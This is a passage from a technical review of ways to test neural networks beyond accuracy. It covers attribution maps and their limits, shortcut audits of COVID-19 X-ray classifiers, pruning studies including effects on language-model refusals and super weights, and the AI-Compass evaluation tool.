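The team then edited X-rays by hand to test whether the highlighted features affected the classifier. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size.

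| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top of a negative image | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

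This is strong evidence that the classifier used the markers and shoulder position in these images. But each row describes an edit to a single image, so the table does not show how often such features determine the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts may also work in an external test. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on external images and they attribute an unmeasured share of the rest to shortcuts that carried over.

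Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that a classifier may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many of them. DeGrave reports that the developers of earlier COVID-19 classifiers had published only one to three attribution maps each.

Researchers can also test for shortcuts without attribution. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. These results are easier to interpret than an attribution map, but they cover only the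 shortcuts that someone thought to test for.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random values, working from the output layer towards the input, and compared the new maps with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look very different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

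| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which scores regions using a late layer of the network | The maps change substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM | The maps stay almost the same when the weights are random |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | The signs of the scores change, but the object remains visible |

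Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. An engineer who used such maps to debug a network would learn mostly about the input image rather than the network.

Each integrated gradients score includes the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with a black baseline the shape of a bright object shows up in the map even if the gradients are noise. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of a large image classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell almost to zero. But when they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and a person could still make out a bird in the map. Many displays show only the size of the scores, so they hide the change in signs.

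*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test because most of the original images contain one main object, so two very different networks might both give high scores to that object. The study instead built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object and passed, as did the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation's original failure therefore depends partly on the images and does not prove the method useless on every task.

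Passing the original test doesn't prove much either. A method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern would pass, because new weights would produce a new pattern. Some other evaluations reward methods whose maps change little when the image changes slightly, but a method that ignores the model can do well on this measure of stability. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that current versions of the measure can also penalise changes in attribution unfairly. For example, the map should change if the network's own computation has changed.

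### Looking for an unknown shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues knew roughly what to look for because Zech and colleagues had already linked pneumonia classifiers to hospital markers. An auditor of a new system may have no such lead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial signals to the training images, confirmed that the trained models relied on them, and measured whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know what the signal was.

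Feature attribution, scores for human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples were all ineffective in tests where the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This makes sense for saliency maps, because a map can highlight the background without showing that the blur matters. The attribution methods also sometimes suggested that models relied on a signal when they did not.

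*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a shortcut with those of models that don't. If the explanations differ, they contain useful information. But an auditor usually has only one model, and no version known to be free of shortcuts to compare it with.

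### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

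The problem appears even with one feature. All three functions below output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in each case.

| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 1 | Output rises |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | No change |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 1 | Output falls |

Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which effect to expect. Sundararajan and colleagues used the middle function to argue against the plain gradient, but both methods give correct values for it. The gradient is 0 because a small change to x does nothing, and the integrated gradient is 1 because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

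The general theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls, from the attribution alone. For any rule the user adopts,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate,

where both rates are for the least favourable model of each kind. Flipping a coin does equally well. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
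- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

The proof uses the second assumption to change the function between the baseline and the input, but not near the input, so that the attribution takes any desired value. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers. It also concerns the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to explain.

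To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether attributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether attributions identified the features with large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

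The image experiments are less relevant to an audit like the COVID-19 one because they examined single pixels, while DeGrave and colleagues edited whole markers and shoulder regions. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so using larger regions doesn't restore a guarantee.

The theorem also qualifies a claim by DeGrave and colleagues, who preferred Expected Gradients partly because it provably gives importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. Features that never affect the output do get a score of zero, but so can features that do affect it. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients give x₂ a score of zero, yet lowering x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that read Shapley values near zero as a sign that eligibility rules had no effect on survival, which may be true but isn't guaranteed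 by those values.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar pattern for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP scores correlated weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with how much the output changed when researchers altered a feature, but did not correlate significantly with the direction of the change. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

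### From explanation to assurance

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions directly, by changing the input and running the model again. For one feature, they describe a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

- ε is the smallest change in output that matters.
- δ is how far the feature may move.
- L is the steepest rate at which the output can change.
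- n is the number of times the tester runs the model.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. If L is 100, the tester needs about 575 runs for a 90% chance. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten pixels take roughly 20,000 runs at L = 1, so searching a whole photograph this way is infeasible.

The best argument for attribution is that it can help researchers choose which few changes to test, even if a map proves nothing by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues used it this way on a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the team to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

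An engineer might examine attribution maps for thousands of images and suspect that the pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of crossings. The engineer could then erase the stripes from 1,000 images of pedestrians and, as a control, erase patches of plain road of the same size. If missed pedestrians rise from 10 to 60 without the stripes but only to 12 in the control, the detector depends on the stripes, whether or not the maps were accurate. If the suspicion is wrong, the engineer has wasted some time editing images. A shortcut that doesn't show up in the maps is more dangerous, because nobody will design a test for it.

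DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support requiring it to look for faults, but not to show that none remain. An explanation describes how a model produced one output, whereas assurance requires evidence that a property holds across the intended use. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. No similar calculation can derive a limit on the failure rate from 3,000 maps that highlight the pedestrian.

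## What does removing parts of a network reveal?

An engineer can confirm a suspicion raised by an attribution map by editing the image and running the detector again. The same approach works inside the network. The engineer prunes some weights by setting them to zero, and if the detector still gets 95% of the test images right, its accuracy on those images did not depend on the pruned weights.

Deleting a set of weights shows only what happens when that whole set is removed and the rest of the network stays in place. Suppose two neurons in a pedestrian detector both respond to legs, and the detector needs only one of them. Deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both makes the detector miss pedestrians. A tester who deletes one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

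Those two neurons make a poor backup for each other, although they look like what a safety engineer would call redundancy. A good backup fails for different reasons from the main component. A radar, for example, can still detect a person when glare ruins the camera image. The two neurons receive the same image, were trained on the same data and run on the same chip, so glare would probably defeat both. Many other removable weights contribute almost nothing, so they don't serve as backups at all.

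### Estimating the cost of a deletion

Deleting each weight in turn and rerunning the tests would take millions of runs. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), estimated the cost from the shape of the loss instead. They wrote the change in the loss E as a Taylor series:

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + smaller terms

- δuᵢ is the change to weight uᵢ. Deleting the weight means δuᵢ = −uᵢ.
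- gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight.
- hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes.
- hᵢⱼ describes how two different weights interact.

Three assumptions simplify this. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the gradients are zero. If weights don't interact, the third sum disappears. If the loss is nearly quadratic, the smaller terms do too. For one weight, this leaves

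δE = ½ h δu²

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a curvature of 1, and another is 0.1 with a curvature of 50. Deleting the first raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, while deleting the second raises it by ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25. Magnitude pruning, a simple and still common method that deletes the smallest weights first, would delete the second weight even though this raises the loss twice as much.

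A first-order Taylor score keeps only the gradient term, so deleting a weight u with gradient g changes the loss by about −g × u. At a minimum of the training loss, this score is zero for every weight when averaged over the training data, but it can still be useful on other data. If the weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.3 on night images, deleting it would raise the loss on those images by about 0.15.

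Ignoring interactions between weights can produce large errors. Suppose the loss is (u₁ + u₂ − 1)² and both weights are 0.5. Each has a curvature of 2, so the formula gives a loss increase of 0.25 for deleting either weight and 0.5 for deleting both, but deleting both raises the loss by 1. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticises the assumption that interactions can be ignored. In Le Cun and colleagues' test on a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable weights, the predicted and actual losses agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, then diverged, partly because interactions became more important.

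### Why the test leaves out retraining

When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance. Companies that want a smaller, faster network normally retrain in this way. But retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones, so the result shows what a smaller network can learn. To find out what the original network was using, testers leave the remaining weights unchanged.

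Pruning a network without retraining it gives later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training. This mismatch may cause some of the damage, as blacked-out pixels may in deletion tests. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) uses a small amount of retraining to "heal" such a mismatch. A collapse after pruning is therefore weaker evidence than stable performance, and reporting results both with and without retraining is more informative than reporting only one.

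Most of the experiments below retrain the network or prune it gradually during training, so they are better evidence about compressed networks than about which parts the original networks relied on.

### What stable accuracy hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the pruned copies' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned copies.

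| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The significance threshold was p ≤ 0.05, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance even if pruning affected every class equally. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are only slightly more than that, but the 637 at 90% are far more. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains, as the average drop among the affected classes was much larger than the average rise.

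The images that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently were already hard for the unpruned networks, which got only 39.81% of them right. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the affected images were therefore badly labelled, and some were the rare or difficult cases that a safety test most needs to cover.

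*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces such differences to the gradients and curvatures of each group. Suppose 90% of the training images show day scenes and 10% show night scenes, and a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of +0.1 on the day images and −0.9 on the night images. The average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. By a first-order Taylor approximation, deleting the weight therefore leaves the average loss unchanged, but it lowers the loss by 0.05 on day images and raises it by 0.45 on night images. The paper also describes a retraining method that largely removes the disparity.

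In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly pruned and retrained networks to measure how much they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 0.5 points. They measured this on both ordinary and corrupted test images. The table gives their results for pruning individual weights.

| Network | Removable on ordinary images | Removable on corrupted images (average) |
|---|---|---|
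| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

For some kinds of noise, almost none of ResNet20 could be removed. How much of a network is redundant therefore depends on the test data as well as the network. An engineer who measures redundancy on clear summer images learns little about how much of the network is needed in snow. Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed 90% of the weights. Accuracy was 40% lower than that of the unpruned networks on images with shot noise, a grainy kind of corruption, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness.

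### Adversarial attacks and explanations

Findings conflict on whether pruning reduces adversarial robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which pruned networks were at least as robust as the originals and three in which they were less robust.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that pruning can make networks more robust to attack. They removed filters, the small pattern detectors in image networks, and then retrained on ordinary images only. Accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack, rose by 3.68 points for ResNet56 and 0.64 for MobileNetV2 but fell by 2.21 for VGG16. The largest gain, 4.29 points, came with another way of choosing which filters to remove.

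Even after the 3.68-point gain, ResNet56 classified only about 25% of the attacked images correctly. FGSM is a weak attack, so these gains might disappear under PGD.

Jordao and Pedrini also deleted single filters without retraining, which comes closer to testing the original network. For about 80% of the filters, deletion raised accuracy under the FGSM attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than one point. They counted any increase, however small. When they allowed no loss of ordinary accuracy, the share fell to about 8%.

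A smaller network might at least be easier to explain. *Less is More* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 37,500 small tasks for online workers. In one experiment, workers saw only the 10% of each image that Grad-CAM rated most important and were asked to name the object. The experiment collected 2,500 answers for each network.

| Weights remaining in the pruned layers | Correct answers |
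|---|---|
| All | 85.84% |
| 1/2 | 86.40% |
| 1/4 | 82.08% |
| 1/8 | 81.20% |
| 1/32 | 81.32% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning helps, but the gain from keeping half the weights is only 0.56 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about ±1.9 points if the answers are independent. The drop when only a quarter of the weights are kept is too large to be noise. In another experiment, people compared heat maps and chose the one they found more reasonable. They very slightly preferred the maps from the network with one eighth of its weights, but agreed with each other little more often than they would by chance.

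The naming task also gives higher scores to maps that highlight what people expect to see, so an accurate map of a detector that relies on crossings would score badly.

Automated measures of interpretability also give inconsistent results. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning left the interpretability of ResNet-50 unchanged until accuracy fell, but *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning made the saliency maps of a ResNet-18 more faithful.

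### Removing layers and single weights from language models

Large language models consist of dozens of similar layers, each of which adds a correction to a running list of numbers. A layer that adds little seems a natural candidate for removal. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* describes a method that deletes the block of consecutive layers whose input and output are most alike, then retrains the model slightly. This removed a substantial fraction of the deepest layers with little drop in performance on question-answering benchmarks. The paper suggests that models may not be using those layers properly.

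Later work found that how much performance a model appears to lose when layers are removed depends heavily on the benchmark. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several small open models and retrained them on answers the original models had written. A Llama model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

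The difference was starkest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Pruning cut Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining all the remaining weights on the benchmark's own training problems raised it only to 51.5%. A Qwen model fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Shrestha and colleagues had limited data and computing power, so they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

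Multiple-choice tests are forgiving because the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. A written solution can fail at any step. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. But accumulated errors don't explain all of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers without retraining and tested the model on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Without certain middle layers, Llama often got even the first token of the answer wrong, so the deletion had damaged its ability to do arithmetic.

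At the other extreme, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight among billions could reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing evenly among ten possible next tokens.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. Deleting the weights at the locations Yu and colleagues had published for five models ruined all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Such a benchmark can understate the damage to a model that no longer produces usable text.

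Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights in the other five models and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they also chose the weights differently for these models, so the models may have critical weights elsewhere. The result confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar concentration in models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Removing a handful of these experts sharply lowered output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. A model can therefore have whole layers that seem removable and still have a single point of failure, which redundancy in safety engineering is meant to prevent.

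### Safety behaviour after compression

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken this training even when general performance holds up. *UniComp* (2026) compares pruning with other compression methods on 30 datasets covering safety, fairness and similar properties, and finds that retained performance does not reliably predict retained safety. The effects vary by model and method, and a Llama model's safety scores mostly held up well.

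Pruning and quantization can both damage a model's refusals. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp break in refusals between 30% and 50% pruning. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits instead of deleting it, preserved them better. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found damage from pruning only 10 to 20% of the weights, though the amount differed between models. It also gives an example of a refusal that disappeared under 4-bit quantization.

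An average score can miss such changes because gains and losses cancel out. If 60 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by one percentage point even though 11% of answers changed. Dutta and colleagues, cited in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), found that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers in this way while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

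Pruning can also make a model safer, but the result depends on which weights are removed as well as how many. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that searches for weights linked to unsafe answers and removes them, about 3% of the total. This reduced unsafe output and kept the model useful. When 3% of the weights were removed uniformly instead, the usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 2.70. Models pruned with *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), a method designed to limit social bias, gave fewer unsafe responses than after standard pruning.

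The components that seem responsible for refusals may not be essential to them. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* identifies 30 components that appeared critical to refusals. When the researchers disabled them in a model with half its weights already removed, the model refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when they disabled random components.

### Do removable weights mean overfitting or danger?

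A network with many removable weights may have overfitted, meaning that it has memorised details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Le Cun and colleagues started with a similar concern, since theory and experience at the time suggested that networks with too many weights generalise poorly. Their pruned network was indeed slightly more accurate.

But the removable share doesn't measure overfitting, which is the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Liebenwein and colleagues point to research suggesting that extra weights help training find solutions that generalise. In their results, the removable share was 98% for both VGG16 and WRN16-8 on ordinary images, but differed greatly between the two on corrupted images. A better way to check for overfitting is to test the network on newly collected images, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

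The inference that a network is unsafe because its weights can be removed is weaker still. It depends on networks with more removable weights failing more often in use, which none of these studies tested.

Hooker et al. and Liebenwein et al. lean towards the view that capacity which seems spare on the benchmark helps with rare or corrupted inputs. The losses under corruption support this, but they don't prove that a network needs the extra weights. When Liebenwein et al. included nine kinds of corruption in training and retraining, they could again remove about 85% of ResNet20's weights, and its performance on other corruptions became more stable. The smaller network had enough capacity to handle corrupted images but had not learned to do so from ordinary ones. However, the other corruptions were of the same broad types as those in training, so the network could still perform poorly under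 an unfamiliar kind of shift.

Light pruning may also affect robustness differently from heavy pruning. When Jordao and Pedrini removed 10% of ResNet56's filters, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.58 points. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning where the data may shift unexpectedly, which is a sensible default for networks used in cars.

For the pedestrian detector, the most useful result is a comparison of day and night accuracy. Suppose the detector makes 450 errors on 9,000 day images and 50 on 1,000 night images. The engineer deletes 40% of the weights without retraining, and the errors change to 430 by day and 110 at night. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.6%, but night accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. A compressed version therefore needs its own night test, as does any retrained version.

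## Does combining robustness, attribution and redundancy tests tell more than accuracy?

Robustness tests, attribution and pruning can each reveal differences between two detectors with the same accuracy, and each can find faults that the others miss. Several research groups have therefore used such tests together. The results describe a model better than accuracy alone does, as long as they are reported separately. Merging them into one score can hide serious faults, and no study has yet shown that better results across the tests predict fewer failures in use.

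### Why combine the tests?

Suppose a set of robustness tests finds 60% of the faults in pedestrian detectors, an attribution audit finds 50% and a pruning test finds 30%. If the three miss faults independently, the probability that all of them miss a given fault is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14, so together they find 86%. But tests that use the same images miss some of the same faults. If a fifth of the faults appear only in conditions that the images lack, the three tests together can't find more than 80%.

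Pruning can also connect the robustness and attribution tests. Suppose attribution maps suggest that the detector relies on the stripes of crossings, and an engineer finds 20 filters that respond to stripes. The engineer deletes them from one copy of the detector without retraining it and, as a control, deletes 20 random filters from another copy. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 contain a pedestrian.

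| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pedestrians missed | Pedestrians missed with stripes erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 40% | 10 | 60 |
| Without the stripe filters | 94.5% | 39% | 58 | 61 |
| Without 20 random filters | 95.0% | 39% | 12 | 63 |

Without the stripe filters, the detector misses nearly as many pedestrians on ordinary images as on images with the stripes erased, so its dependence on crossings comes from those filters. Accuracy under attack barely changes when they are removed, so robustness depends mostly on other parts of the network. If accuracy under attack had fallen to 10%, robustness and the crossing shortcut would depend on the same filters, and trying to repair the shortcut might make the detector easier to attack. Measuring only ordinary accuracy would have shown a change of half a point.

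### Using attribution to measure coverage

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, combined attribution with coverage in a tool called DeepImportance. Neuron coverage treats all neurons alike, whereas DeepImportance looks for those that contribute most to the network's answers and checks whether the tests exercise them in different combinations. It works in three steps:

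1. For each training image, start with the score of the network's answer and divide it among the neurons, layer by layer. Add up each neuron's share over all the images and keep the m neurons with the highest totals in one layer.
2. Group each of these neurons' outputs on the training data into clusters of similar values. An algorithm chooses the number of clusters for each neuron.
3. List every combination of clusters across the m neurons. Coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests reach.

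The first step uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The relevance of neuron j is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the neuron's output, wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. If three neurons contribute 3, 1 and 0 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 3, 1 and 0.

The tiny detector with five neurons missed a person pushing a bicycle at night, even though its three test images activated every neuron. If those images are also its training set, the three neurons with the highest total relevance are torso, legs and wheel. Each has two possible outputs, so there are eight combinations. The three images reach only two of them, so they cover 25% of the combinations, compared with 100% neuron coverage. Adding the image of the person with the bicycle raises the 25% to 37.5%, because it activates all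 three neurons, which is a new combination.

However, a person pushing a bicycle by day gives the same combination, and the detector recognises that person. If the tester had already added the daytime image, the night image would not raise coverage, because the darkness neuron is not among the top three.

Including more neurons would solve this in a network with five neurons, but larger networks have too many combinations to cover. Even in a small digit-reading network, the 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer form about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations with two clusters each. Gerasimou and colleagues therefore used between 6 and 12 neurons. Twelve neurons gave up to 69,984 combinations, of which a test set of 10,000 images could cover at most 14%.

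They tested the method on networks for handwritten digits, small photographs and steering. First they altered the pixels most relevant to each answer and measured how far the chosen neurons' outputs moved. In one digit network the average distance was 4.18, compared with 0.93 for neurons picked at random. This comparison is partly circular, since they used relevance propagation to choose both the pixels and the neurons. A neuron with large outputs also tends to receive more relevance, and its outputs can change more.

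Next they added noisy copies of the test images. Coverage was always slightly higher when the noise affected the most relevant 2% of pixels than when it affected the same number of random pixels. For one network with six chosen neurons, it was 65.8% against 64.2%. They also cite higher coverage after adding adversarial examples as evidence that the measure helps to find defects. But adding ordinary images can raise coverage just as much, as Chen and colleagues found for other criteria.

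### AI-Compass

AI-Compass (2024) puts robustness, attribution and pruning tests in one tool. It grew out of ML-Compass, which Jin, Zhu and colleagues presented in *POSTER* (2023), a three-page conference paper. The tool has five modules:

- **Basic metrics** include accuracy and precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.
- **Basic mutants** alter the data, for example with noise, missing data or wrong labels.
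- **Robustness analysis** runs 11 adversarial attacks on image classifiers, including FGSM and PGD.
- **Interpretability** produces attribution maps and calculates insertion and deletion scores.
- **Neuron analysis** prunes the network by one of four methods and measures it again.

The tool can also measure attack success and attribution scores before and after pruning. This is similar to the stripe-filter test, except that a drop in confidence after pruning would also change the attribution scores.

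The developers tried AI-Compass on two models for each of three tasks. They used CIFAR-100 for image classification, SST-2 for classifying short texts as positive or negative, and COCO for finding objects in photographs. The image classifiers were ResNet-50 and the older, simpler VGG-16.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy with added noise | 38.0% | 39.7% |
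| Average success of white-box attacks | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Average insertion score (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| Average deletion score (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy after 50% Taylor pruning | 5.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy after 50% Greg-2 pruning | 77.9% | 70.9% |

The table contains information that accuracy does not. For example, ResNet-50 leads by 6.7 points on clean images, but noise removes that lead. However, several of the developers' conclusions don't follow from their results.

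#### Altered data

The 1.7-point difference under noise is probably real for these two networks, although the developers say it is not statistically significant. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±1.4 points. The difference may still not hold for the two designs in general, because in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, retraining ResNet-50 with a new random seed changed its accuracy on pixelated images by similar amounts.

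Two of the other data tests measure nothing about the networks. Shuffling the data left every figure unchanged, as it must if the network classifies each image separately and only the image order changes. Wrong labels lowered accuracy to 71.3% for ResNet-50 and 65.3% for VGG-16. These are almost exactly nine-tenths of the original accuracies, as expected if the tool changed 10% of the test labels at random, which would leave the networks' predictions unchanged.

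#### Attacks

The developers conclude that VGG-16 is more robust because the white-box attacks succeed slightly less often against it. Most of the 1.4-point gap comes from the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which succeeded on 80.5% of attempts against ResNet-50 and 68.2% against VGG-16. Without that attack, the gap is 0.3 points. PGD succeeded on 99.99% of attempts against ResNet-50 and 99.16% against VGG-16, so neither network is usefully robust to it. The developers also ran each attack with its own default settings, so the 11 attacks may have allowed changes of different sizes.

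Averaging is even more misleading for the two text classifiers, called TextCNN and AB-LSTM:

| Attack | Success against TextCNN | Success against AB-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.6% | 97.7% |
| I-FGSM | 85.8% | 75.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| SINI-FGSM | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| PGD | 86.4% | 99.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 83.4% |

AB-LSTM has the better average, but an attacker can choose PGD, which almost always succeeds against it. FGSM, which takes a single step, also succeeded far more often against AB-LSTM than I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which take many. Athalye and colleagues consider this pattern a warning sign of a weak attack. The 48.9% therefore probably reflects a weak attack, and it is the main reason AB-LSTM's average looks good.

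The developers also tested transfer attacks, in which an attacker designs altered images on one network and uses them against another. They conclude that VGG-16 is again more robust than ResNet-50, but this depends on what the rows of their results represent. The attack success rate is 54.9% in the ResNet-50 row and VGG-16 column, and 49.2% in the VGG-16 row and ResNet-50 column. These figures support the conclusion if the rows list the network under attack, but contradict it if the rows list the network used to design the images.

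The table's rows are labelled "Test Model", which fits the reading that they list the attacked networks. On that reading, images designed on VGG-16 fool ResNet-50 54.9% of the time, and VGG-16 is the more robust of the two. But papers on transfer attacks commonly use the rows for the source networks, on which the attacker designed the images. If this table does too, images designed on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 54.9% of the time, and ResNet-50 is more robust. Even on the first reading, VGG-16 does not do consistently better, although the developers say it does. TI-FGSM, one of the 11 attacks, succeeded more often against it whichever network the images were designed on.

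#### Attribution

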